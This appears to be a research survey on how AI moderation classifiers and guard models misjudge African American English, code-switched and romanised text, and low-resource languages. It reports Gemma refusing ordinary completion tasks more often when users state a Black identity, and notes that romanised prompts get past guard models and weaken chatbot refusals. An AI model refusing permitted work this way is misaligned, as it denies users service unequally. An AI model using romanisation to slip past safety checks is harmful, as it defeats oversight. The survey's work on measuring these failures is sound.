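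Vocabulary explains much of the difference. About 2.25% of the AAE tweets contained a spelling of the n-word that many Black people use casually, compared with 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets with that spelling, most of the gaps shrank and some reversed. For example, the classifier trained on the smaller crowdworker dataset labelled 57.8% of these AAE tweets as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned ones.

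Vocabulary may not fully explain why classifiers flag AAE tweets more often. Among tweets containing a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on the larger crowdworker dataset labelled 7.4% of AAE tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned tweets as hate speech. Something besides the insult raised the AAE tweets' scores, but it could have been other words that the researchers did not control for.

### The same error with identity terms

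A classifier can similarly learn to falsely associate words that name a group with toxicity. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Dixon and others, which found that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared disproportionately often in toxic comments in its training data. Dixon and others proposed measuring such errors with artificial test sentences.

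Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. Sabadin and colleagues report that a significant number of the queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often exchange mock insults, which can build solidarity and help people cope with real hostility. Adding harmless sentences about gay people to the training data might correct the score for "I am a gay man", but it probably wouldn't teach a classifier to recognise a friendly insult.

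*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services in 2024 and found that they still made errors with identity terms. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech, and flagged too many harmless texts about Black and LGBTQ people. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, though only half were toxic. All five services also missed hate expressed without identity terms or slurs. These tests compare texts about different groups, so they don't measure how the services treat AAE.

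### How one threshold produces unequal flagging

*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) gives an example of how a threshold turns a difference in scores into a difference in treatment. The open classifier toxic-bert gave "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" a toxicity score of 0.68. With "Muslim" in place of "Christian", the score was 0.90. At a threshold of 0.70, a service would flag only the second sentence.

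The choice of threshold also affects how unequal the flags are. Suppose a detector's scores for harmless messages in standard English follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Harmless AAE messages average 0.5 and harmful messages in either dialect average 2.5, with the same spread. (Scores between 0 and 1 can be converted to a scale like this.)

| Threshold | Harmless standard English flagged | Harmless AAE flagged | Ratio | Harmful messages caught |
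|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 1.9 | 93.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 | 69.1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.6 | 30.9% |

Raising the threshold reduces false positives for everyone but makes the ratio between the groups more unequal. At a high threshold, the classifier wrongly flags few speakers of African American English (AAE), but they make up a larger share of the people it wrongly flags.

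Ghimire also ran toxic-bert on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 tweets in standard English. The mean toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard English. For "identity hate", the means were 0.046 and 0.005. Half of the AAE tweets scored below about 0.05 for toxicity, so the high mean came from a minority with very high scores. At every threshold except the extremes, the model flagged a larger share of the AAE tweets.

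Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless, although some may have been toxic, so the flagged shares are not strictly false positive rates. The two sets also contained different tweets, so differences in topic and vocabulary could account for some of the gap. Toxic-bert is an old model, and Ghimire did not test the successor that its documentation recommends.

Ghimire attributes the bias to a shortage of African American English (AAE) in the training data, which leads a model to associate unusual grammar with toxicity. A shortage can't be the main reason in Sap and colleagues' first dataset, which contained many AAE tweets, almost all labeled "offensive". Adding more AAE tweets labeled the same way would have reinforced the error.

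### Whether newer models share the bias

Large language models also rate AAE as more toxic, at least in confrontational messages. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote 20 messages in standard English and made an AAE version of each by changing the grammar, for instance adding the habitual "be" or replacing "isn't" with "ain't", and by spelling words to reflect pronunciation. Each pair has the same content, so topic can't explain the results, though it might in the Twitter studies.

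Eighteen of the 19 models labeled the African American English (AAE) versions toxic more often, and the average gap was 9.1 percentage points. All 19 labeled them angry more often, by an average of 15.3 points. But every message expressed confrontation or frustration, so the test doesn't show how often a model would flag a friendly message in AAE. The models also answered a yes-or-no question about toxicity without a moderation policy, and having one might have changed their answers.

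Dorn and colleagues found a similar problem in systems that detect emotions. Judged against labels from AAE speakers, SpanEmo, a popular model, wrongly detected anger in 60% of tweets with many AAE features, compared with 25% of other tweets. The GPT models they tested also made this mistake more than twice as often on AAE. A service that used anger scores as a warning sign of possible harm would carry this bias into its moderation.

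One possible cause of dialect bias is how developers prepare training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes research by Deas and others which found that automated quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American English (AAE) from the text used to train language models. AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. A biased filter can therefore leave later models with fewer examples of the dialect to learn from.

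*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) reports a more reassuring result. Three small language models rated the toxicity of statements, most of them produced by software, in 60 language varieties. Accuracy in a dialect differed from accuracy in the corresponding standard variety by only 1.5 to 8 points on average. But the models matched human ratings only about 49% of the time, and a model can be consistent across dialects while often being wrong in all of them. Two dialects can also have similar accuracy but different errors, with more false positives in one and more misses in the other, as Sap and colleagues showed with their classifiers.

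Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, audited four moderation models, four general language models and Perspective on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or derogatory sense. Cohen's kappa between the models and the annotators' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 overall. For the n-word, nearly every model agreed with Black annotators less often than expected by chance.

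About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always gave that answer would be 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, an open guard model, flagged every reclaimed use. Its developers designed it for chatbot conversations, not social media posts, which may partly explain this failure.

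The annotators judged the posts assuming that the author belonged to the group, which a platform often can't know. The audit also covers slurs, not AAE grammar, and most of the models date from 2024. Neither Chance and Chang nor Hartmann and colleagues compared the same message in AAE and standard English, so their audits don't show how much guard models and commercial services penalise the dialect itself.

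### Refusals and moderation flags

Haq and Saldías instead studied whether a chatbot answers a request. They asked Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 to complete 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user stated an identity, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In others, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in AAE, Singaporean English or standard English.

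Qwen never refused. Almost all of Gemma's refusals were "soft", meaning they avoided the task without citing a safety rule, for instance with a request for the full prompt.

| Version of the request | Soft refusals by Gemma | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stated Black identity | 630 | 28% |
| Instruction in AAE | 116 | 5% |
| Instruction in standard English | 95 | 4% |
| Instruction in Singaporean English | 16 | 1% |

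Stating a Black identity therefore had a far larger effect than writing in AAE. But much of the increase seems to come from adding any personal introduction, because 848 of Gemma's 1,705 soft refusals came when the user claimed to be White or Singaporean, an average of 19% of prompts for those versions. After adjusting for differences between prompts, the researchers estimated that refusals were 7.5 percentage points more likely with the Black introduction than with the White one.

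The AAE result is weaker evidence because it rests on one rewritten instruction, which the researchers drafted with a language model's help. The sentence openings stayed in standard English.

A moderation flag marks the text itself as harmful, whereas a chatbot may refuse because of the topic, the user's introduction or a misinterpretation of the task, even if it wouldn't rate the user's words as harmful. A chatbot may also comply when a teenager writes, "He be practising every day, help me make him a card," but the same model could give that sentence a higher toxicity score than its standard English equivalent. Gemma's answer to an instruction in AAE therefore doesn't contradict Törnberg's results or show that Gemma would moderate AAE fairly.

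Both studies suggest that models treat a stated identity differently from a dialect. In Törnberg's tests, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more employable than people with typically White names, but rated people who wrote in AAE as much less employable. He suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to check. An audit that only changes names or stated identities could therefore miss bias against a dialect.

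### Attempts to reduce the bias

Relabelling a large dataset is expensive, so some researchers have tried to remove information about dialect while training on the existing labels. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (Iftimie and Zinn, 2020) tests two such methods on the larger crowdworker dataset. Both add a second classifier, called an adversary, which predicts a tweet's dialect from the main model's internal representation of the text. The main model learns to detect harm while making the adversary's predictions as inaccurate as possible.

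In the first method, the two take turns. The adversary learns to recognise the dialect, and the main model then adjusts to minimise

α × (error in detecting harm) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 0.5)

A guess of 0.5 means the adversary can't tell the dialects apart. Iftimie and Zinn set α to 0.05, which put most of the weight on hiding the dialect. In the second method, both classifiers learn at once, but the main model reverses the training signal from the adversary, so it changes in the opposite direction from what would help the adversary.

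Neither method had much effect when AAE tweets in the training data were labeled abusive more often than white-aligned ones. Iftimie and Zinn then removed white-aligned tweets until both dialects had the same number of tweets and the same mix of labels. The table shows how often each model wrongly applied a label after this change.

| Method | "Abusive", AAE | "Abusive", white-aligned | "Hateful", AAE | "Hateful", white-aligned | Overall accuracy |
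|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 10.7% | 4.9% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 77.7% |
| Taking turns | 8.6% | 4.7% | 4.4% | 5.8% | 77.0% |
| Reversed signal | 8.6% | 5.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 74.9% |

Both methods reduced false "abusive" labels on AAE tweets but increased false "hateful" labels on both AAE and white-aligned tweets. The models treated the two dialects more similarly partly because they made more errors on white-aligned English, which does not help AAE speakers.

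The test may also underestimate what the methods achieved, because its labels came from the same crowdworkers as the training labels. If annotators had wrongly labeled an AAE tweet abusive and a debiased model correctly classified it as harmless, the test would count the model's answer as an error. Measuring progress properly requires at least a test set with more reliable labels, such as those from people who speak the dialect.

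A service could instead set a higher threshold for AAE. In the bell-curve example, raising it from 2 to 2.5 for AAE messages would cut false positives from 6.7% to 2.3%, the same rate as for standard English. But the detector would then catch only 50% of harmful AAE messages instead of 69%. If AAE speakers mostly write to one another, they would also receive most of the additional harmful messages that get through. Sabadin and colleagues warn that lowering a detector's sensitivity to a dialect also reduces protection for its speakers. The service would also have to guess each writer's dialect, which comes close to guessing their race.

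Rewriting a policy can have a similar effect. When Chance and Chang stated in the policy for ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, that reclaimed language is not a violation, F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, which increases the risk of missing real abuse. The larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests the model may have separated the two slightly better, although Chance and Chang conclude that it mainly became more lenient.

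These trade-offs arise because a threshold or a lenient policy changes how many messages a detector flags without improving how accurately it ranks harmful AAE messages above harmless ones. Reducing both kinds of error requires a more accurate ranking, and that probably requires harmful and harmless examples labeled by annotators who can tell them apart.

### Young people who borrow from AAE

The bias could also affect young people who don't speak AAE but use words from it. If a classifier that scores only text has learned to associate "finna" ("about to") with offence, it will raise the score of any message containing the word, whoever wrote it. Dorn and colleagues note that other groups, such as queer communities, have adopted features of AAE, and youth slang shares words with queer slang.

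The Twitter data suggest how this could happen. The casual spelling of the n-word was 15 times as common in AAE tweets as in white-aligned ones, but Davidson and colleagues had far more white-aligned tweets, so the word appeared in about 25,000 AAE tweets and 22,000 white-aligned ones. One of their classifiers labelled more than half of the tweets containing the word in each group as hate speech, so the word's effect on its output was not limited to AAE speakers. But many people find this word offensive when outsiders use it, so some of those flags may have been right. Flagging a harmless borrowed word such as "finna" would be a clearer mistake.

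The bias may affect other young people less than it affects AAE speakers. Someone who borrows a few words without using the habitual "be" or other AAE grammar avoids any penalty for the grammar. As a word spreads, newer training data may also contain more harmless uses of it, and more annotators will know what it means. A detector trained on older labels would not benefit from either change.

Sap and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues, Ghimire and Törnberg all compared dialects, not age groups, so their results can't show how far the bias extends to other young users. A direct test could take harmless messages from teenagers who don't speak AAE and replace each word borrowed from AAE with a standard English equivalent. The difference in how often a detector flagged the original and edited messages would measure the effect of the borrowed words. Running the same test on messages from teenagers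 who do speak AAE would show how much of that effect the two groups share.

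## Code-switching and romanised text

People who switch languages within a sentence usually take the grammar from one language and some of the words from another. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) calls the first the matrix language and the second the embedded language.

The harmless sentence "Coach ne aaj practice mein mere gun gaaye" means "The coach sang my praises at practice today." Hindi is the matrix language, so the verb "gaaye" ("sang") comes last and "mein" ("at") follows "practice". Only "coach" and "practice" are English. "Gun" is a Hindi word for "virtues", and to sing someone's virtues is to praise them.

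### How a detector can misread a harmless sentence

The Hindi word for "virtues" is spelled "gun" in Latin letters, so a word list that contains the English word "gun" would flag a romanised Hindi sentence about virtues. The two words look nothing alike when the Hindi is written in Devanagari, its own script.

Romanised Hindi also has no standard spelling. People may write "gaaye", "gaye" or "gae", and "mein", "me" or "mai", which already gives nine versions of the sentence. A classifier trained on one version may not recognise the others. Some spellings are also ambiguous, since "gaye" can mean "went" and "me" is an English word. *Mind Your Language* (Kapoor, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) lists unfixed spelling, grammar, vocabulary and meaning among the reasons why abuse in Hindi-English is hard to detect.

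Some systems identify the language of a message before judging it. *X-Guard* (2025) describes a guard system that passes English text straight to its safety model but first translates other languages into English. If the system misidentified the coach's sentence as English, the safety model would receive "gun" untranslated. Such mistakes happen in informal text. In *RideKE*, Etori and Gini (2025) ran a standard language-identification program on Kenyan tweets about taxi apps, and the language it reported most often after English was Indonesian, ahead of Swahili.

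Word splitting can make the problem worse. A model whose vocabulary is mostly English might keep "coach", "practice" and "gun" whole but break "gaaye" into "ga" and "aye". The whole words then suggest shooting practice, while the verb that shows "gun" means "praise" has become two meaningless fragments.

Romanisation doesn't always make classification worse, because models also break up words in other scripts. Gupta and colleagues describe research in which converting examples to Latin letters improved classification because more of the text then matched the model's mainly English vocabulary.

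### Sheng, Hindi-English and Spanish-English

Sheng combines English, Swahili and words from other Kenyan languages. It began among young people in working-class parts of Nairobi and has since spread to other age and social groups. *The Evolution of a Sociolect to a Political Tool* (Chomba and Wangungu, 2025) traces its development from a youth code into a language of political protest.

A detector needs more than English and Swahili to handle Sheng. One tweet collected by Etori and Gini complains about drivers with "kucancel trips ndio wanajua lately", roughly "cancelling trips is all they know lately". "Kucancel" joins a Swahili prefix to an English verb, so a program that assigns each word to one language can't label it correctly. Sheng also has its own changing slang, which the researchers needed native speakers to identify by hand. Their best model for classifying tweets as positive,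 negative or neutral was right 69.2% of the time, and all the models leaned towards "neutral", a tendency that would cause a harm detector to miss hostility.

*Psychosocial Features for Hate Speech Detection in Code-switched Texts* (Ombui, Muchemi and Wagacha, 2021) studies hate speech using about 50,000 labelled tweets from Kenyan election campaigns, written in English, Swahili and Sheng with some words from other local languages. Earlier studies had often discarded mixed sentences as noise. In one tweet, the English part says that a politician will be sworn in as the rightful president, and the Swahili part tells Kikuyus, an ethnic group, that they will be left with their "thief". A detector that processed only the English would miss the insult.

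The researchers grouped words with related meanings into families, whichever language they came from, and trained classifiers on how often each family appeared. The best F1 was 0.83, with precision of 0.81 and recall of 0.85. That is a good result for campaign tweets, but the researchers found the tweets by searching for ethnic group names and hate-related terms, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work on ordinary teenage conversation. *HateDay* (2024), a study of hate speech on Twitter, lists only two Kenyan datasets, and both focus on ethnic, religious or political hate, not bullying.

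Hindi-English has attracted more research. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) tested whether detectors can distinguish a slur aimed at a woman from the same slur in a sentence that condemns it. They generated 163 pairs of romanised sentences, with one misogynistic and one harmless sentence in each. In 72 pairs, both sentences contain the same slur. For example, one says that a woman was called the slur, and the other adds "galat hai" ("is wrong") to say that nobody should call her that.

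The best of five simple classifiers labelled 84.7% of the test sentences correctly, but got both sentences right in only 71.2% of the pairs. It wrongly flagged 31.9% of the sentences that condemned a slur and missed 25.0% of those that used one. Some labels are debatable, because a sentence reporting that a woman was called a slur may not be misogynistic. The test has no English version, so we can't tell how many of these errors came from mixing languages. A large language model labelled everything correctly, but it had also helped to create the test.

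How a writer switches between languages can help a detector identify hate. *Code-switching patterns can be an effective route to improve performance* (2020) cites evidence that English-Hindi speakers prefer to swear in their dominant language. Adding information about where writers switched raised macro-F1 for detecting hate in Hindi-English text by 3.36% in one comparison and 17.7% in another. But a detector could also learn to mistake a community's usual way of switching for a sign of hate, much as older classifiers learned to treat AAE as offensive.

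The closest evidence for Spanish-English comes from *NLP-CIC at SemEval-2020 Task 9* (2020), which studied sentiment rather than harm. Vulgar words misled its classifier mostly when they were in English, even though the classifier's word representations came from Spanish. The paper doesn't establish why.

### The same posts in English and Tamil-English

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues found that a moderation system often took a different action on a post when its language changed. The system used mBERT, a small multilingual model that they had trained to recognise hate in English, and kept the thresholds chosen for English. It took a different action on 26.5% of the 3,017 test posts when they were changed from English to machine-generated Tamil-English, and on 55.7% when they were changed entirely to Tamil.

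The table also includes two rules the researchers tried for reducing errors. One sends a post to a human when the model is less than 96.5% confident. The other does so when the English and Tamil-English versions receive different actions.

| Version and rule | Sent to review per 10,000 posts | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,380 | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Tamil-English | 2,970 | 10.4% | 1.1% |
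| Tamil | 6,370 | 6.0% | 0.9% |
| Tamil-English, low confidence to review | 4,170 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Tamil-English, disagreements to review | 3,550 | 4.6% | 0.3% |

Mixing therefore added 1,590 reviews per 10,000 posts. If each review took one minute, moderators would need 49.5 hours instead of 23. If they had no extra time, posts in Tamil-English would wait longer for a decision.

The low threshold for review helps explain why the workload grew so much. The system allowed a post only if it scored below 0.031, so a harmless post whose score rose from 0.02 to 0.04 would go to a moderator. Of the harmless posts that the system allowed in English, 33.9% went to review in Tamil-English and only 1.5% were flagged outright. Posts that were already borderline were more likely to be flagged. Of the harmless posts that went to review in English, 28.3% were flagged in Tamil-English, including one that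 said there was nothing bad about being a Muslim.

The system also treated hateful posts more strictly in the mixed version. Of those it had wrongly allowed in English, it sent 79.3% to review and flagged 12.1%.

Results differed greatly between models. With MetaHateBERT, the share of harmless posts flagged rose from 2.9% to 43.6%. HateBERT's output never changed, but only because it sent every post to review.

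### What the disagreement rule would cost

The disagreement rule keeps an action only if the system chooses it for both versions of a post. Compared with judging the Tamil-English version alone, it cut wrongly allowed hate from 1.1% to 0.3% and false flags from 10.4% to 4.6%, but required 580 more reviews per 10,000 posts. The confidence rule produced fewer false flags but let through more hate and needed more reviews.

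This comparison favours the disagreement rule because the rule used the original English post as well as the mixed one. A real service would receive only the mixed post and have to translate it. If its translation were as good as the original English, it could instead judge the English alone. That would need 2,170 fewer reviews per 10,000 than the disagreement rule, but it would allow more hate and flag more harmless posts.

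Poor translation would add disagreements that have nothing to do with harm. *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) compared the labels that language models gave to Urdu texts and their English translations. In a sample of 125 texts, GPT-4o changed its label for 12.0% when the English came from Google Translate and for 24.8% when it came from NLLB-200, an open translation model. A rule that sends a text to moderators when its two labels disagree would have sent about twice as many texts with NLLB-200, the weaker translator.

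The Tamil-English results also depend on how well machine-made text represents what people write. The English originals came from a benchmark of text written by language models, and software then mixed in the Tamil. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues inspected 500 random pairs by hand and removed about a quarter of the generated examples for changes of meaning or other faults, which may have made the test easier. Some odd sentences remained, including one that contains "racial group indigenous", where the adjective follows the noun, unlike normal English or Tamil word order. The system may have reacted partly to such wording.

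Sheth and colleagues cite evaluations in which people found only 60–65% of synthetic mixed text acceptable. Automatic checks are a poor substitute for these judgements. *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text* (2025), a study of English-Spanish, found that scores based on similarity to a reference sentence correlated only weakly with human ratings, and that a language model acting as judge did moderately better.

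### When romanisation hides harm

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in Bangla, with more misses. The study tested language models and guard models on 2,049 chatbot prompts, each written in Bangla script, in romanised Bangla and in Bangla mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that each system classified as safe.

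| System | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six language models | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| Gemma 4 | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |

Romanising text increased misses far more than mixing languages did, although Gemma 4's miss rate barely changed and Llama Guard 3's fell. PolyGuard and IndicGuard, both built for multiple languages, missed about twice as many unsafe prompts in romanised Bangla as in Bangla script. This fits the high miss rate for romanised Hindi in the eleven-language test. Changing the form of a request can also weaken a chatbot's refusals.

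The miss rates are probably overestimates. The researchers labelled prompts by applying fixed rules to the categories of older datasets, and one rule counts every prompt in a "mental health" category as a request for harmful help. A model that called an ordinary question about depression safe would therefore be counted as missing harm. This labelling problem can't explain why miss rates rose when the text was romanised, because the labels stayed the same.

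The study is less informative about false positives. On average, the language models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of safe prompts in Bangla script, but 576 of the 698 safe prompts were customer complaints that software had made from product reviews. Such complaints are much easier to recognise as harmless than a friendly insult or a message that condemns abuse.

Romanised text isn't always harder, even in South Asian languages. Kara-Isitt and colleagues found that labels changed less between the original and its English translation for Roman Urdu and mixed Urdu-English than for Urdu script. But they had only one dataset each for the romanised and mixed forms, so the difference may come from the particular posts rather than the form of writing.

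### Training on the forms people use

Kabir and colleagues also trained a small classifier on Bangla prompts. When trained only on Bangla script, it had a macro-F1 of 87.2 out of 100 on Bangla script but 39.4 on romanised text. When trained only on romanised text, it scored 80.2 on romanised text but 44.7 on Bangla script. When the training data included both forms and mixed text, it scored 87.8 on Bangla script, 84.4 on romanised text and 88.3 on mixed text.

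Much of the weakness therefore came from missing examples. The scores would probably be lower in practice, because the same software romanised the training and test prompts, and real users' spelling varies more.

Singapore's government technology agency and a local university built LionGuard 2, a classifier trained on text that people had written. Everyday writing in Singapore often uses Singlish, a variety of English that mixes in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. An existing OpenAI model turns each text into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. The researchers leave this model unchanged and train only a small classifier, with 0.85 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to detect harm from those numbers.

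The classifier gives one overall safe-or-unsafe score as well as scores for six kinds of harm. Some kinds have two levels of severity, such as discriminatory statements and hate speech. The design requires

0 ≤ P(level 2 or above) ≤ P(level 1 or above) ≤ 1

so the classifier can't rate a text as more likely to be hate speech than to be at least discriminatory. Retraining takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor.

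Of the 26,207 training texts, 20,333 were comments from Singaporean forums and similar sources. Three language models labelled them all. The researchers had tested six models and chosen the three that agreed best with six human annotators. The other texts were examples from public English datasets and comments rewritten as chatbot questions.

Tan and colleagues compared LionGuard 2 with its predecessor and six other moderation systems on 17 datasets, 13 from Singapore and four in general English. LionGuard 2 had the highest F1 on 12 of them, leading on two of the four English datasets and every Singapore one except the three in Tamil. The table gives F1 out of 100 for Singlish and Tamil on three public tests.

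| Test | Singlish: LionGuard 2 | Singlish: best other system | Tamil: LionGuard 2 | Tamil: best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RabakBench | 88.1 | 69.6 | 66.6 | 73.4 |
| SGHateCheck | 98.8 | 89.6 | 64.5 | 75.3 |
| SGToxicGuard | 99.7 | 94.7 | 71.5 | 87.6 |

The test probably gives LionGuard 2 some advantage. RabakBench uses the same harm categories that LionGuard 2 was trained on, and every system had to use a threshold of 0.5, which may not suit the others. F1 also doesn't show whether a system's errors were mostly misses or false positives.

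A comparison of training data gives clearer evidence that local examples matter. The same classifier averaged an F1 of 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments and 45.3 when trained only on public English data. Training on both raised the average to 81.5. Adding comments that a language model had translated into Malay and Tamil made the results worse, possibly because the translations lost some of the hostility.

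The researchers also added random misspellings, punctuation and capitalisation changes to the Singlish texts in RabakBench. LionGuard 2's F1 score fell from 87.1 to 85.6, and OpenAI's moderation service fell from 64.0 to 52.2. Random errors are a limited test of informal spelling, though, because people tend to misspell words in similar ways.

Good local data was not enough by itself. When Tan and colleagues replaced the OpenAI model that represents the texts with each of five alternatives, F1 on RabakBench's Singlish texts fell to between 44.6 and 64.2. A team that copies the design for Sheng would therefore need to collect labelled messages and check whether the underlying model represents Sheng well.

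### Misses, false positives or unstable decisions

In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tested two safety filters on mixed-language prompts. University students and other participants in Ghana, Nigeria and India had written the prompts, which led image generators to produce harmful pictures. The researchers compared the filters' results on the original prompts with their results on English versions in which Google Translate had translated the non-English parts.

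Out of every 10,000 prompts, Google's ShieldGemma labelled 213 unsafe in English but safe in mixed-language form, and 157 the other way round. For Perspective, the numbers were 527 and 497.

Changing a single word could change the verdict. "A man serving raw pork in a masjid" was rated safe, but the same prompt with "mosque" was rated unsafe. (The paper doesn't specify which filter gave these verdicts.) Conversely, a mixed-language request for a picture of a man holding "igiya" (Hausa for "rope") was rated unsafe, but the English version was rated safe.

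The paper emphasises harm that gets past the filters. Of the prompts each filter flagged in English, ShieldGemma passed 39% as safe in mixed form and Perspective passed about 25%. But Perspective also flagged nearly as many prompts that it had passed in English, so its overall flag rate was 20.9% in English and 20.6% in mixed form. A team that watched only total flags would see almost no effect, even though about one verdict in ten had changed. Nobody judged which verdicts were right, so the changes can't all be counted as errors, and some may come from the translation.

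The most consistent effect of language mixing and romanisation is therefore unstable decisions. Verdicts changed in three comparisons, but the Tamil-English one produced more false positives, the Bangla one more misses and the PLACES one nearly equal changes in both directions.

One likely reason is that detectors treat unfamiliar text differently. The language models in the Bangla study rarely labelled anything unsafe without clear evidence, so they usually classified harmful text as safe when they couldn't interpret it. The Tamil-English system tended to give unfamiliar text higher scores. The thresholds then determine what happens to a message. If a detector gives a score of 0.3 to a message it can barely interpret, a service with a single threshold of 0.5 allows the message, one with a threshold of 0.2 flags it, and the Tamil-English system sends it to a moderator.

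The direction of the error also depends on which words the detector recognises. If it recognises an English slur but not "galat hai" ("is wrong"), it will flag a sentence that condemns the slur. It may also miss a Hindi insult in an otherwise English sentence. Training on the languages and spellings that users actually write should reduce both errors, whereas moving a threshold mostly reduces one by increasing the other.

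## Languages with little training data

Most of the world's more than 7,000 languages have little text for training a detector, and the number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text it has. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) lists the amount of text for ten African languages in MADLAD, a large collection of web pages. Swahili has at least 71 million speakers and about 2,400 megabytes of text. Oromo has 37 million speakers but only 88 megabytes, and Wolof has 5 million speakers and 5 megabytes.

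A language model trained on little Wolof will often misinterpret it. Training the model to recognise harm also requires labelled examples, people who can label them, and knowledge of which words are harmful in which places. Low-resource languages usually lack all of these.

### Finding examples and annotators

In *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) describe collecting and labelling tweets in 15 African languages. Twitter's data service supported only two of them, Amharic and Tigrinya, so for the others the researchers searched by keyword, account name and location. To find more keywords, they contacted social media influencers, who asked their followers to submit abusive words. Existing language-identification software made many mistakes, partly because people mixed languages or wrote one language in two scripts, so the researchers trained their own. Because crowdsourcing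 sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk had no annotators for these languages, they recruited and trained native speakers.

Local knowledge mattered even for single words. In northern Nigeria, "aboki" means "friend", but in the south it can be an insult. An annotator who knows only the northern meaning would miss the insult, and a word list that included "aboki" would flag northerners greeting their friends. Such words were part of the reason most of the Hausa tweets in a pilot sample were harmless. For Hausa and several other languages, annotators then picked out tweets that looked harmful before the main labelling began.

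Some languages still ended up with very few hateful tweets. This table gives the F1 on hateful tweets, out of 100, for a small classifier trained on one language, the same classifier trained on all 15, and GPT-4o with 20 labelled examples in its prompt.

| Language | Hateful tweets in the dataset | Trained on this language | Trained on all 15 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| isiZulu | 147 | 69 | 80 | 68 |
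| Yoruba | 150 | 7 | 12 | 53 |
| isiXhosa | 210 | 66 | 72 | 38 |
| Amharic | 2,246 | 77 | 78 | 68 |
| Tigrinya | 2,940 | 83 | 85 | 64 |

Every test set contained at least 100 tweets of each class, which left at most 50 hateful Yoruba tweets for training and tuning. The classifier trained on them recognised almost no hate. The isiZulu classifier had just as few and did far better, so the number of examples can't fully explain the poor Yoruba result. Adding examples from other languages helped a lot in isiZulu but only slightly in Yoruba. GPT-4o was much better than the classifiers in Yoruba but much worse in isiXhosa. A method that works in one low-resource language may therefore fail in another, so a team needs a test set in each.

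The classifier trained on all 15 languages had an average macro-F1 of 74 across them, compared with 68 for GPT-4o. The comparison favours the classifier because its training and test tweets came from the same collection. GPT-4o also dates from 2024. Muhammad and colleagues advise against using any model trained on their data to remove posts automatically, because the risk of false positives is high. They want a native or near-native speaker involved in the decisions.

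### What machine translation can supply

Translating labelled English data is much cheaper than recruiting annotators. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built a guard model for 17 languages from 1.91 million samples, 1.47 million of them translated from one English dataset. They labelled the English samples and gave each translation the label of its English original. GPT-4o labelled the other 0.43 million samples, which were real conversations between people and chatbots.

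Translating English training data works best for harms that are the same everywhere. A request for help writing a phishing email is harmful in any language, so its translation is a useful training example. Translation can't supply harms that are missing from the English data. Translating "friend" into Hausa may produce many harmless examples of "aboki", but none that use the word as an insult, as some people do in southern Nigeria. A detector trained on the translations would learn only the friendly meaning. *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of Polish, also warns that translated safety data may not capture the nuances of the target language.

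Kumar and colleagues had annotators check 50 items in each language. The annotators rated the translations' quality at 81 out of 100 on average, and their majority labels for the English and translated versions almost always matched. But the same people judged both versions of each item, so one judgement may have influenced the other. The check also covered only harms already in the English data.

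The researchers also trained versions of the model on each type of data separately. These are the results for the version built on Qwen2.5.

| Training data | F1 on PolyGuard's own translated test | F1 on other multilingual tests | Recall on a further group of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| Real conversations only | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |

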